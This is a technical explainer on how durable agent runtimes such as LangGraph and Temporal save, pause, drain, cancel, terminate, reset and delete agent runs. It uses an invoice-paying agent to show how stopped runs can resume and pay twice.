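# Pausing and terminating AI agent runs in durable runtimes

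## What does a durable agent runtime save when a run stops?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and then carries them out. A run is one execution of an agent, from start to close. A durable agent runtime is software that saves the agent's progress outside the process running it, so that the run can continue after that process stops. LangGraph, an open-source library from the company LangChain, and Temporal, a workflow engine, both do this. Developers want this durability, but it also means that an operator who stops the process has not necessarily stopped the run. A retry, a scheduler, a colleague or another program may later resume it from the saved state.

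### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called a harness, carries out the model's requests in a loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this loop in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The harness sends the model a prompt, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model responds with text, tool requests or both. The harness runs the requested tools, adds their results to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model responds without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a fix to failing software tests. Over four rounds of the loop, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports that all three pass.

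Nearly everything the agent knows about its task is in that growing conversation. In a plain program, the conversation is held in the memory of one process, and the operating system reclaims that memory when the process dies. If someone kills the agent just after it edits the file, the edit stays on disk, but the test output and the reasoning behind the edit are lost, and a new process has to start again from the user's request. The first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, had this problem. It kept the conversation record, the harness and the agent's working files in one container (an isolated environment on a server), so when a container failed, the session was lost, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. The engineers then moved the record out of the harness into an append-only log, a list that programs can add to but not alter. If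 a harness crashes now, a new one finds the log by the session's identifier and continues from the last event.

### The purchasing agent

Take an agent that handles a company's invoices in five steps:

1. It reads an invoice from a supplier.
2. It asks a language model whether the invoice is valid.
3. It waits for a manager's approval.
4. It pays the supplier 4,000 euros.
5. It emails the supplier to confirm the payment.

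Ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and the model makes a single judgement, so this agent has much less freedom than the one that repairs tests. The hard part is step 3, because a manager may take three days to answer. A plain process would have to stay alive until then with the invoice and the model's verdict in memory, and a server restart would lose both. DBOS, which sells a durable execution library, demonstrates this common situation with a similar agent in *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents*. The agent handles refunds, and for any order above a price threshold it emails a manager and waits for a click on "approve" or "reject". The demonstration includes a button that crashes the system, and after the restart the agent resumes the pending refund.

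### Snapshots and event logs

Durable execution means saving a program's progress so that it can survive interruptions. It is older than language-model agents, and workflow engines such as Amazon's Simple Workflow Service (SWF) were already using it to run long, multi-step business processes. AWS's *Workflow execution closure in Amazon SWF* describes an execution as open until it closes as completed, canceled, failed, timed out or terminated, and Temporal's list of closed statuses is nearly the same. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) puts Temporal in one "production lineage" with Cadence, AWS Step Functions and Azure Durable Functions. Agent developers have since adopted the same approach. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) discusses LangGraph's checkpoints alongside these engines, and *Events*, from the language-model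 company Mistral AI, describes a workflow product that relies on the same append-only history as Temporal.

A runtime saves either snapshots of the run's state or a log of what happened from which it can rebuild the state.

LangGraph saves snapshots of an agent's state, called checkpoints. A developer writes the agent as a graph whose nodes are functions, and the library executes the graph in rounds called super-steps. Nodes due in the same round run in parallel. At the end of each round, LangGraph writes a checkpoint with the current values of the agent's state and the names of the nodes to run next. A thread ID groups the checkpoints of a series of runs. LangChain's *Checkpointers*, which covers version 1.2 of the library, describes a graph with two nodes, A and then B, that produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B. By the same count,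 the purchasing agent, with one node per step, leaves seven checkpoints if it runs to the end. LangGraph also stores each node's output when the node finishes, so if one of several parallel nodes fails, those that finished need not run again.

To resume a run, LangGraph loads a checkpoint and runs the nodes that the checkpoint lists as next. It restarts a half-finished node from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped. For this reason, LangChain's *Durable execution* tells developers to put payments, file writes and other actions with outside effects into separately recorded tasks.

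How much of this LangGraph saves depends on a setting. In "exit" mode it saves only when the graph finishes, fails or pauses for a human, so a crash in the middle loses everything since the start of that execution. The "async" mode writes each checkpoint while the next step is running, and "sync" writes it before the next step begins. LangChain warns that in the JavaScript version, even under "sync", the first node can run before any checkpoint is safely stored. A new thread that crashes at that point looks the same as one that was never started, so an operator who wants to know later whether the purchasing agent had begun on an invoice would need a record kept elsewhere.

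Temporal keeps a log called the event history. The developer writes the agent as workflow code and puts every step that touches the outside world, such as a model call or a payment, into an activity. Processes called workers execute the code. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order through the system, and the purchasing agent would follow the same process. When the workflow code reaches "read the invoice", the worker sends the Temporal service a command to schedule the activity instead of calling the function directly. The service records an event when the activity is scheduled, another when a worker starts it, and a third, with the result, when it completes.

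If the worker crashes in the middle of a task, the service records a timeout, after ten seconds by default, and schedules the task again. A worker then fetches the event history and reruns the workflow code from its first line with the original input. It compares each command the code produces with the history instead of sending it. If the history shows that an activity completed, the code receives the stored result and the activity does not run again. Once the history has no more matching events, the worker resumes sending commands and the run continues. Temporal calls this replay.

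Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same commands in the same order. Temporal gives the counterexample of a reporting program that draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run, it draws 84 and starts a timer. On replay, it draws 14, skips the timer and tries to schedule the report. The replay cannot continue because the log has a timer at that point.

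Temporal requires determinism of workflow code, not of activities, and its walkthrough lists calls to language models among the things activities are for. The restriction is therefore mild for agents as long as each model call sits inside an activity, even though a model may answer the same question differently twice. In the purchasing agent, the model returns its verdict on the invoice once, Temporal stores it, and every later replay reads the stored verdict. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* treats the restriction as a serious obstacle because it says durable engines forbid non-deterministic activities, but Temporal allows them.

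Rebuilding a run also requires the program's code, since the log holds only what the code did. Temporal, DBOS and a similar engine called Restate all match a recorded call by its position in the sequence of commands, according to *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026). If developers change the code while a run waits for the manager, they can add a marker declaring the new version compatible with the old history, but the engine cannot check whether they are right.

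The table compares the two designs after the manager has approved but before the payment has begun. It assumes one node or activity per step. In Temporal, the approval arrives as a signal, a message sent to the run from outside.

| | LangGraph (snapshots) | Temporal (event log) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Thread ID | Workflow ID and run ID |
| Entries so far | Five checkpoints: empty, input, and one after each of steps 1 to 3 | A start event with the input, three events each for reading the invoice and calling the model, and the signal, plus bookkeeping events |
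| Invoice and model's verdict | Values in the latest checkpoint | Results inside two "completed" events |
| Manager's approval | Value in the latest checkpoint | Content of the recorded signal |
| Next step | Written down: the payment node | Not written down: replay reaches the payment and finds no event for it |
| Payment and email | Nothing | Nothing |

Some systems combine the two designs. LangGraph 1.2 has a beta feature, DeltaChannel, that stores only the changes to a long value, such as a conversation, and rebuilds the full value by replaying them. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets a developer run the nodes of a LangGraph graph as Temporal activities.

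### Why a halt counts as a failure

Temporal and LangChain both designed their systems to survive crashes, and this shapes how the systems handle any interruption. Temporal promises that after a crash, a run resumes "as if the failure never occurred". Its overview of workflow executions says the code runs "effectively once and to completion", whether that takes seconds or years. LangChain guarantees that a run can continue from its last recorded state after either a system failure or a deliberate pause. When an operator kills a worker on purpose, the worker stops responding just as it would after losing power, and the runtime handles both cases by continuing the run.

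Temporal resumes an interrupted run automatically by handing the interrupted task to any available worker. It even treats the failed replay of the reporting program as a temporary fault and retries it until someone repairs the code. With the LangGraph library alone, a crashed run stays where it is until some program calls the graph again with the same thread ID and no new input. Calling it with new input starts fresh work on top of the old state.

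Killing the process does not end the run, as step 3 shows. Suppose that during the three-day wait an operator suspects the invoice is a forgery and kills the process. In LangGraph there may be no process to kill. LangChain explains that a node that asks for human input saves the state and returns control to the calling program, and the graph then waits indefinitely. In Temporal, everything the killed worker held is also in the log. If the manager, unaware of the suspicion, approves on the third day, the approval reaches the saved run in either system, and a worker or a fresh call to the graph then pays the 4,000 euros.

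### Process, saved run and outside world

A stop can therefore act on the process or on the saved run, and the operator in that story acted on the wrong one. Several operations act on the saved run, and their names are easy to confuse.

Pausing a run stops it so that the runtime can later continue it from its saved state. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* describes a pause for incidents and investigations. The run makes no new progress until someone lifts the pause, although activities already under way may finish. Canceling a run requests a stop, and what follows depends on the runtime. In Temporal, the workflow code receives the request and can release resources or undo earlier steps before it closes. Terminating a run closes it so that the runtime will not continue it. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* presents this as the fallback for runs that cannot respond, because the code never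 receives the request and cannot clean up.

Closing a run does not delete its saved data. Temporal records who asked for the stop and why, and keeps the closed run's event history until a retention period ends. If an operator has turned on archival, a copy goes to separate storage and outlasts that period, according to Temporal's *Archival*. LangGraph's storage interface has a separate operation that deletes all of a thread's checkpoints and stored outputs. Someone who wants to be sure that nobody can continue the purchasing agent has to ask about this saved data too.

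Restoring a run means returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing from there. LangGraph then runs all later nodes again, including model calls and requests to other services. If someone restores the purchasing agent to its state after step 2, the agent asks the manager again and, if the manager approves again, pays a second time. A reset in Temporal combines two of these operations. According to Temporal's *Glossary*, it terminates the run and starts a new one, under the same workflow ID, from an earlier point in the history.

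None of these operations reaches the bank. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and sorted them by what a restored checkpoint covers. LangGraph restores the framework's own state, such as messages and pending steps. Cline, a coding agent, restores project files and can restore the task history with them or separately. E2B, which rents out isolated machines for agents, restores a whole machine, including the memory of running processes, so there even the process is part of what the system saved. In slightly simplified notation, their model of a recovered agent is

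X = (S_K ⊕ ρ, W_t)

where S_K is the saved state of the components K that the checkpoint covers, ρ is whatever state the remaining components happen to be in, and W_t is the outside world as it stands at the moment t of the recovery. Widening K, even to every component of the agent, leaves W_t as it is.

For the purchasing agent, W_t contains the supplier's bank balance and inbox. If the process dies after the bank has accepted the payment but before the runtime has recorded it, the saved run still lists the payment as the next step. Terminating the run then prevents a second payment but does not reverse the first. Getting the 4,000 euros back requires a new action, such as a refund request or a call to the bank. In Temporal, that happens automatically only if the developer wrote it into the cancellation code.

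## What do LangGraph's ways of stopping a run leave behind?

There are four ways to stop a LangGraph run. A developer can write a pause into the agent's code, the program running the agent can ask it to stop after the current step, someone can kill the process, or a client of LangChain's hosting software can send a cancel call. Each can leave a thread that a later call can continue. Even a cancel call that deletes the run's checkpoints can do this, because it can return the thread to an earlier unanswered question. Only deleting the thread, by hand or through an expiry setting, removes everything a later call could continue from.

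### What a thread contains

The component that writes and reads checkpoints is called the checkpointer. In LangChain's example of A and then B, it stores a state with two fields. The field `foo` holds one piece of text, and `bar` holds a list. Node A sets `foo` to "a" and adds "a" to `bar`, and node B does the same with "b". The developer has given `bar` a reducer, a function that combines a new value with the old one, in this case by joining the lists. The field `foo` has no reducer, so each new value replaces the last. After one call with both fields empty, the four checkpoints hold these values:

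| Step | `foo` | `bar` | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | not yet set | [] | START |
| 0 | "" | [] | A |
| 1 | "a" | ["a"] | B |
| 2 | "b" | ["a", "b"] | none |

Each checkpoint has its own ID and a pointer to the one before it. The checkpoints share a thread ID, and the checkpointer cannot save state or resume a run without it.

The value in the last column determines what a stopped run does next. If someone kills the process while B is running, the newest checkpoint is from step 1, with B as the next node. An empty call (one with the same thread ID and no new input) then runs B. Once the graph has finished, an empty call runs nothing and returns the saved result.

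The column does not show whether the next node has started. In the purchasing agent, the checkpoint after step 3 lists the payment as next both before the agent contacts the bank and while the bank is handling the request.

When some nodes of a super-step have finished and others have not, LangGraph stores the outputs of the finished nodes, which LangChain calls "pending writes". These are not full checkpoints. A restore always starts at a super-step boundary, so if the agent paid the supplier and sent the email in parallel, nobody could restore the thread to the moment between the two.

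### What survives a kill

LangChain's Python and JavaScript documentation describe the three durability modes differently. The Python documentation dates from July 2026 and the JavaScript documentation from November 2026.

| Mode | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| "exit" | A kill loses everything since the current call to the graph began | Same |
| "async" | Small risk of losing checkpoints | Same |
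| "sync" | LangGraph stores each checkpoint before the next step starts | A kill can lose recent checkpoints |

LangGraph's JavaScript version starts its writes during the run and, under "sync", waits for them only before the call returns. In that version, "sync" is therefore safer than "async" only if the call finishes, and it gives little protection if the run is killed partway through.

LangGraph treats an `interrupt()` as an exit, so even in "exit" mode it saves the purchasing agent's thread when it pauses for the manager. The manager's approval starts a new call. If someone kills the process during step 4, "exit" mode loses the approval and the thread is back at step 3, waiting for an answer. In Python's "sync" mode, the approval is already in a checkpoint, so the next empty call goes straight to the payment. The less durable "exit" mode gives the manager a second chance to refuse, but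 the thread then has no record that a first payment may have gone out.

None of this helps if the checkpointer keeps its data in the process's own memory. LangChain supplies an in-memory checkpointer for experiments and recommends a Postgres database for production.

### Pausing with interrupt()

A developer calls `interrupt()` inside a node at the point where the agent needs an answer from outside. According to LangChain's Python documentation of November 2026, the function raises a special exception, and LangGraph catches it and pauses the run. To continue, a program calls the graph with the same thread ID and `Command(resume=...)`, which carries the answer. The node then restarts, and `interrupt()` returns the answer.

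The restart repeats anything the node did before calling `interrupt()`. If step 3 emails the manager and then calls `interrupt()`, the manager gets the same email again after clicking "approve". LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the call or in a separate node, and to re-read prices, stock and policies after a long wait.

Two coding mistakes can make a pause go wrong. If a developer wraps the call in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception before LangGraph does, and the graph does not pause. The other mistake is skipping a question when a node restarts, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order within the node. Suppose a node asks whether an invoice is genuine and then whether to pay it in full. If the restarted node skips the first question, LangGraph uses the manager's "yes, it is genuine" as the answer to the second.

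An unanswered question in one branch of a graph can also hold up independent branches. In *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked on LangChain's forum how to pause one part of a graph while the rest continued. A contributor tested this on version 1.2.9 with one branch waiting at an `interrupt()` and an independent branch of two nodes, c1 and then c2. Node c1 ran because it was due in the same super-step as the question, but c2 did not run until someone had answered. The contributor also answered one of three pending questions in a test. LangGraph's list of interrupts still showed all three, although its list of next nodes had shrunk correctly, so an operator can't rely on the list of interrupts to count open questions.

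The operator who suspects a forged invoice cannot use `interrupt()` to stop step 4, because it pauses a run only where the developer placed it. If the developer had put one at the start of the payment node, the run would pause before contacting the bank. An empty call would not get past it, because the node would reach the same `interrupt()` without an answer and pause again. LangGraph also has breakpoints, which a developer sets before or after a node when building the graph. An empty call does get past a breakpoint. Recovery code makes the same call after a crash, so a script that restarts failed runs would also release an agent held at a breakpoint before the payment. LangChain recommends breakpoints for debugging and advises against them for human approval.

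### Draining a run

A drain request stops a run from outside the graph's logic. It requires version 1.2 of the Python library or 1.4 of the JavaScript one. The program that starts the run passes in a control object and later calls `request_drain()` on it, for instance when the operating system tells the process to shut down. LangGraph finishes the current super-step, saves a checkpoint and raises a `GraphDrained` exception. Calling the graph again with no new input resumes the run. LangChain presents this as a way to free a machine without losing work, and recommends resuming the run when the process next starts. Each run needs a new control object because, as LangChain's *RunControl* explains, a used one stays drained.

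A drain never interrupts a node. If the operator requests one during step 4, the payment goes through, and the saved thread lists only the email as next. If the request arrives during step 5, the graph finishes normally and nothing remains to resume.

Retries also run to their end first, which can take a while. By LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, which covers the JavaScript library in November 2026, a node with a default retry policy makes up to three attempts, with waits of half a second and one second between them. Suppose the payment node has such a policy and a limit of 120 seconds per attempt. A drain requested as the first attempt starts might take effect only after

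3 × 120 + 0.5 + 1 = 361.5 seconds,

or about six minutes, give or take the random variation LangGraph adds to the waits. By then the agent may have contacted the bank three times. LangChain advises anyone who needs a firm limit to combine the drain with a timeout that cancels the work.

A node can check for a drain request and skip its work, as LangChain's example node does. The example returns the status "skipped", which LangGraph treats as a normal result. If the payment node did the same before contacting the bank, the checkpoint would list the email as next, and the resumed run would send an email confirming a payment that never happened. To prevent this, the developer would have to add a route from "skipped" back to the payment.

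### Killing the process

A kill stops a node partway through, and LangGraph discards whatever it had not yet returned. Cancelling the run from the surrounding Python code has much the same result. CxyZyr did this to let users interrupt a conversation and reported in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution* that the saved messages were always missing some content. A forum contributor explained that the cancelled node's output had never been saved to a checkpoint.

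When the payment node restarts, it may pay again. LangChain's remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with the payment so that the bank can recognise a repeat and ignore it. This works only if the bank supports such keys and the second attempt sends the same one. If the node generates a random key and stops before returning, it will generate a different key when it restarts. Building the key from the invoice number avoids this because the number doesn't change.

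LangChain also suggests generating a random key in an earlier node and using "sync" mode, so that a checkpoint holds the key before the payment starts. But according to LangChain's own account of "sync" from the same month, in JavaScript the payment can start before that checkpoint is in storage. Building the key from the invoice avoids the problem.

If the bank's confirmation never arrives, LangChain tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown and ask the provider before continuing or refunding. The operator who kills the purchasing agent during step 4 is in the same position and should check with the bank before anyone resumes the thread.

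### Cancelling on the Agent Server

Agent Server, LangChain's software for hosting graphs behind a web interface, manages the graphs' checkpoints itself. As of 28 November 2026, a LangChain guide describes two actions for the server's cancel call.

The default action, "interrupt", is different from the `interrupt()` function. It stops the worker executing the run and marks the run as interrupted. The server deletes nothing, and the thread keeps its state as of the last completed step, so someone can later resume from a checkpoint. If the operator cancels the purchasing agent this way during step 4, the thread still lists the payment as next, as it does after a kill in Python's "sync" mode.

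The other action, "rollback", stops the run and deletes its record and every checkpoint it created. The thread returns to its state before the run started, and nobody can resume or inspect the run afterwards. LangChain recommends rollback for discarding a run "and its effects", but it removes only the effects in the server's storage. It doesn't return any money the bank has already sent to the supplier, and the operator loses the saved record of what the agent had done.

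Rollback returns a thread to its state before the cancelled run. LangChain's *Cancel Runs*, the specification of the call for cancelling several runs at once, treats a run as a single invocation of a graph on a thread, so one execution of an agent from start to close can include several runs. The purchasing agent needs two invocations to pay one invoice. The first reads the invoice, gets the model's verdict and stops at the manager's question. The second starts with the manager's answer, makes the payment and sends the email. Rolling back the second during step 4 returns the thread to the moment before the manager answered. The question is open again, and if the manager approves again, the agent pays the invoice a second time. Rollback would clear the thread entirely only if a single invocation had done all the work.

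The cancel call normally returns once the server has accepted the request, and the run stops later. With the option `wait=True`, the call returns only when the run has fully stopped. The operator should use this option before looking at the thread, because a payment node that finishes before the run stops could change which step comes next. Even then, the thread contains only what LangGraph recorded, which may not match what the bank did.

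A client can also stop a run by accident. If a developer sets `on_disconnect="cancel"`, the server cancels the run when the client streaming it or waiting for it disconnects. LangChain offers this so that closing an app does not leave work running. If the manager's browser holds that connection, closing the tab during step 4 cancels the run while the payment is under way.

The table compares the stops in Python LangGraph when each one arrives during step 4. The `interrupt()` row assumes the developer placed the call in the payment node, because it wouldn't work otherwise.

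| Stop | Payment under way | What remains | What a later call can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `interrupt()` before the bank call | Not started | Checkpoint after step 3, with an open question | An answer restarts the payment node |
| Drain request | Finishes, including any retries | Checkpoint after step 4 | An empty call sends the email |
| Kill, "sync" mode | May or may not have reached the bank | Checkpoint after step 3 | An empty call pays, possibly twice |
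| Kill, "exit" mode | May or may not have reached the bank | Thread as it was at the manager's question | A new approval pays, possibly twice |
| Cancel with "interrupt" | May or may not have reached the bank | Run record and checkpoint after step 3 | Resuming from the checkpoint pays, possibly twice |
| Cancel with "rollback" | May or may not have reached the bank | Thread as it was at the manager's question | A new approval pays, possibly twice |

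### Ending a thread that is already waiting

The cancel call returns an error unless a run is pending or running. A graph that has reached `interrupt()` has returned control to its caller, so by that rule there is nothing left to cancel. The call for cancelling several runs can select pending runs, running runs, or all of them across a whole deployment, but LangChain lists no option for paused ones. If an operator cancelled everything in an emergency, any purchasing agent waiting for a manager would still be ready to pay on approval.

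Such threads can be found because the checkpointer can list the checkpoints of every thread it holds, and each checkpoint includes any questions still open.

The simplest way to end a paused run is to refuse the approval it is waiting for. In LangChain's approval example, the caller passes `True` to approve and `False` to reject, so a rejection also resumes the run. If the developer wrote a branch that leads from a rejection to the end of the graph, the run finishes and later empty calls do nothing. Otherwise, what happens after the rejection depends on the rest of the code. An operator can also edit the saved state and attribute the edit to a particular node, which changes the node that LangGraph runs next. Attributing an edit to the purchasing agent's email node should leave no node to run next. The earlier checkpoints remain after a refusal or an edit, so someone could still restore the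 thread to one of them.

Deleting a thread removes those as well. LangChain's *Delete Thread*, a server call as specified in August 2026, takes a thread ID and sets no condition on whether the thread is busy, idle or waiting. Developers who use the library without the server can call the storage interface's `delete_thread` method. LangChain does not specify whether deleting a thread also halts a node at work on it, so it is safer to cancel with `wait=True` first. A separate call, *Delete Run*, removes a run by its ID, but as of December 2026 its specification does not cover the run's checkpoints, so it can't be relied on to end a thread.

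Threads can also expire, but not by default. LangChain's *LangGraph Thread Deletion Runbook* (September 2025) warns that threads without an expiry setting accumulate and can only be removed manually. According to LangChain in November 2026, an operator can set a time limit and choose one of two strategies. "Delete" removes the thread with its runs and checkpoints. "Keep_latest" removes only older checkpoints, so an agent waiting for its manager would still have the checkpoint it needs to continue.

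LangChain has published two incompatible accounts of when a thread's time limit starts under the "delete" strategy. According to *How Thread TTL Works with the "Delete" Strategy*, a support article from February 2026, every new run or checkpoint resets the limit. In its example, the limit is one hour, messages arrive at 0, 25 and 50 minutes, and the thread expires at 1:50, an hour after the last message. According to the November documentation, activity does not reset the limit, so the same thread would expire at 1:00. The newer account is the better guide, but anyone relying on expiry should test it on their own server.

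A one-day limit on idle threads would delete the purchasing agent's thread before a manager who takes three days could answer, while a 30-day limit would let a forgotten approval trigger a payment weeks later. A new default limit with the "delete" strategy does not apply to existing threads, so it would not affect an agent that is already waiting. The operator can instead set a limit on that agent's thread. After a thread expires, its traces in LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service, remain under their own retention rules, so an investigator may still be able to see what the agent did.

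### New input on an old thread

If a caller invokes a graph with new input and an old thread ID, LangGraph merges the input into the saved state through the reducers and starts again from the first node instead of resuming the old work. In the finished two-node graph, for example, `foo` is "b" and `bar` is ["a", "b"]. A new call with `foo` set to "x" and `bar` set to ["c"] replaces the "b" with "x" and extends the list to ["a", "b", "c"]. Then A and B run again, and the graph ends with `foo` at "b" and `bar` at ["a", "b", "c", "a", "b"].

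If a colleague sends the purchasing agent a second invoice on the thread of an earlier one, step 1 therefore starts with the old invoice's data still in the state, possibly including the manager's approval. A graph that skips step 3 whenever it finds an approval would then let the second invoice through because the first was approved. LangChain's documentation doesn't specify what happens to an unanswered question when new input arrives, which is another reason to give each invoice its own thread.

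With the library alone, two simultaneous calls on one thread can overwrite each other's checkpoints, according to the contributor who answered MSJavaScript. The Agent Server avoids this by queuing the second call by default. An operator who cancels a run during step 4 then also needs to cancel the queued one, or the server may start it next. A developer can instead set the server to reject the new call, or to stop the current run and start the new one, using the same "interrupt" and "rollback" actions as the cancel call. Under the "rollback" policy, if a message arrives during step 4, the server deletes the checkpoints of the run that is making the payment.

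## What do Temporal's pause, cancel, terminate and reset commands do?

Temporal's pause, cancel, terminate and reset commands all act on the saved run, and none is certain to interrupt a payment that a worker has already begun. The payment could also be repeated after the run closes, because someone can reset the closed run or start another under the same workflow ID.

### The events each command writes

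Temporal's service adds an event to the history for each command, as Temporal lists in its reference to event types.

| Command | Event | What the worker does next |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | `WorkflowExecutionCancelRequested` | Runs the workflow code, which can clean up and close the run |
| Terminate | `WorkflowExecutionTerminated` | Nothing more for this run's workflow code |
| Reset | `WorkflowTaskFailed`, with the IDs of the old and new runs | Replays the copied history in the new run and continues from there |
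| Pause | `WorkflowExecutionPaused` | Finishes activities already under way but starts no new ones |

Someone stopping a run can't tell from its history whether a worker has begun a pending activity, because the service does not write the activity's "started" event until the activity closes. While the purchasing agent is paying the supplier, the history shows that the workflow scheduled the payment but not that a worker has begun it. The command `temporal workflow describe` shows the current state of each pending activity in an open run, including the attempt number.

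These events record the requester's name, but the client supplies that name and could give a false one. Server version 1.31.0 added a second field, Principal, which Temporal fills in from the caller's login if an operator has turned the field on.

### Cancel

Temporal's *Interrupt a Workflow Execution* compares canceling a run to sending SIGTERM, the signal that asks a process to shut down. The service records the request and schedules a workflow task, which tells a worker to run the workflow code. An error then appears wherever the code is waiting, such as for an activity or a timer. The code can catch the error, clean up and raise it again, and the run closes as canceled.

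Workflows and activities can also ignore a cancellation request by catching the error and not raising it again, according to a contributor in *Workflow Cancellation vs Terminate*, a thread on Temporal's forum. A general error handler around the purchasing agent's steps could do this by accident, much as one can suppress the exception that LangGraph's `interrupt()` raises. An operator who cancels a run should therefore check that a `WorkflowExecutionCanceled` event follows the request.

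Cancelling also needs a working worker. If the operator has already killed every worker, the request stays in the history until one returns.

During step 3, a cancel request reaches the code while it waits for the manager, and the run can close before any payment. During step 4, the result depends on whether the payment activity sends heartbeats, which are messages telling the service that the activity is still working. An activity receives a cancellation request when it sends a heartbeat, so one that sends none runs to its end. In Temporal's Python example, an activity sends a heartbeat every half second in an endless loop. The workflow cancels it after three seconds, and the activity receives the cancellation error at its next opportunity.

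Code that runs in a loop can easily send heartbeats. A payment is often a single request to the bank followed by a wait for the answer, so a developer has to send heartbeats while the request is in progress. Even with heartbeats, the bank may act on a request it has already received.

Activities can receive cancellation requests without a heartbeat in two cases. According to Temporal, the Java toolkit has allowed this since version 1.36.0, released in June 2026, if the server is recent enough. Local activities, which run inside the worker process that executes the workflow code, can also receive them without heartbeats in Python, but Temporal's Java guide says that local activities do not support cancellation.

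Another setting determines whether the workflow waits for the activity to stop. Temporal's *Cancel a Workflow*, a guide to the TypeScript toolkit, describes three options:

- **`TRY_CANCEL`**, the default, makes the workflow's call to the activity fail immediately, although the activity may still be running.
- **`WAIT_CANCELLATION_COMPLETED`** holds the workflow until the activity has acknowledged the request or finished. Without heartbeats, that can take until one of the activity's timeouts fires.
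- **`ABANDON`** makes the call fail without asking the activity to stop.

With the default cancellation type, the purchasing agent's cleanup code can miss a payment. If the code looks for a payment to reverse before the bank has processed the payment, it will find none, and the run will close as canceled. The payment may then go through a few seconds later. With `WAIT_CANCELLATION_COMPLETED`, the cleanup starts only after the payment attempt has ended or timed out. A timed-out attempt may still have reached the bank, so the cleanup code should treat its result as unknown.

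### Terminate

When an operator terminates a run, the service writes `WorkflowExecutionTerminated` with the operator's reason and schedules no further workflow tasks, so termination works even when no worker is available or the code is stuck in an error.

An operator can cancel or terminate many runs at once by giving either command a query instead of a workflow ID. In Temporal, a purchasing agent that is waiting for its manager is still an open run, so one terminate command can close all such runs. LangGraph's bulk cancel has no option for threads paused at a question.

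Terminating a run does not directly stop the worker process that is making the payment. According to Temporal's *Activity Operations*, interrupting a running attempt is best-effort and works through heartbeats. A payment activity that sends no heartbeats keeps running, but its result can't enter the history because the termination event is always the last one. The history then shows a scheduled payment followed by a termination, with no record of whether a worker contacted the bank, which only the bank can confirm.

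### Reset

Reset is for runs that can't continue, usually because their code no longer matches their history. The operator chooses an event, and Temporal replaces the run with a new one that keeps the history up to that event and continues with the current code. The reporting program that drew a different random number on replay is a typical case. Once a developer has removed the random draw from the workflow code, the operator can reset the run to a point before the mismatch.

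Temporal warns that a reset discards any progress after the chosen point, but it erases only the record and does not undo actions such as payments. A purchasing agent reset to an event before its payment can pay twice, as a restored LangGraph thread can. The `temporal workflow reset` command can also reset a batch of runs to their first workflow task, which would make every selected agent start again from reading its invoice, including those that had already paid.

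A reset may also carry the manager's approval into the new run. Mistral AI's *Resetting Workflows* describes a reset that works the same way, with an option to skip replaying signals that arrived after the reset point. Without that option, the new run would apparently receive the old approval and could pay without asking again. Before resetting a Temporal run, an operator should find out whether the new run will receive the old signals.

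### Workflow Pause

Temporal had no built-in pause command for a long time. In the forum thread *Can we pause the workflow within activity*, a contributor told developers to build one into the workflow code, with one signal to pause and another to continue. Like LangGraph's `interrupt()`, this works only where the developer has added it.

Workflow Pause lets an operator hold a run from outside. It requires Server version 1.30.0 or later, with the setting `frontend.WorkflowPauseEnabled` turned on, and version 1.6.0 of the command-line tool. Temporal labels it a pre-release feature, and Temporal Cloud offers it by invitation only.

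While a run is paused, the service hands out no new workflow or activity tasks for it, so the workflow code does not advance and failed activities are not retried. An activity attempt that is already running can still send heartbeats, finish, fail or time out. The service can record the result, but the workflow code does not process it until someone unpauses the run.

Requests from outside get different treatment:

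| Arriving during the pause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Signal, such as the manager's approval | The service records it, and the code handles it after the unpause |
| Query or update, two kinds of call to the workflow code | The service rejects it |
| Cancel request | The service records it, and it takes effect after the unpause |
| Terminate request | The run closes immediately |
| Reset request | The paused run closes and a new run starts from the chosen point |

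The behavior in the first row is a risk for the operator who suspects a forged invoice. If the operator pauses the run during step 3 and the manager approves while it is paused, the approval waits in the history, and unpausing the run then releases the payment. A cancel request sent during the pause would also wait there, and the developer's code would determine what happens when both arrive. An operator who has decided against paying should terminate the paused run instead.

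Rejected queries also make an investigation harder, because nobody can ask the workflow code for its current values. The event history remains readable.

Timers keep running during a pause and can fire, but the code does not react until the unpause. If the purchasing agent gives the manager three days to answer, a day's pause uses up one of them. Workflow timeouts keep running too, so a run can time out during a long pause. If the workflow has a retry policy, a new run may then start. The operator should not expect the new run to be paused, because the pause applied only to the old one.

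Pausing a run does not pause the child workflows it started, which are separate runs, or stop the schedules that start new runs. Temporal has no bulk pause, so an operator with 200 purchasing agents has to issue 200 pause commands and check for runs that began in the meantime. The filter `ExecutionStatus="Paused"` finds the runs that are already paused.

Temporal also doesn't notify the operator when the last running attempt has ended, so a run can have the status "Paused" while a worker is still paying the supplier. The operator can run `temporal workflow describe` repeatedly to watch the pending activities, or wait as long as the longest attempt could take, which the Start-To-Close Timeout limits. If that limit is 120 seconds and a pause arrives just as the payment attempt starts, the service should wait at most 120 seconds, because no retry can follow. A LangGraph drain can take much longer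 because it lets the retries run too. However, the timeout ends only the service's wait, and an activity that sends no heartbeats may continue on its worker.

### Pausing one activity

An operator can also pause a single activity. This feature is in public preview and requires Server version 1.28.0 or later. Temporal stops retrying the activity while the rest of the workflow continues. For example, if the email in step 5 keeps failing, an operator can pause that activity without stopping other branches.

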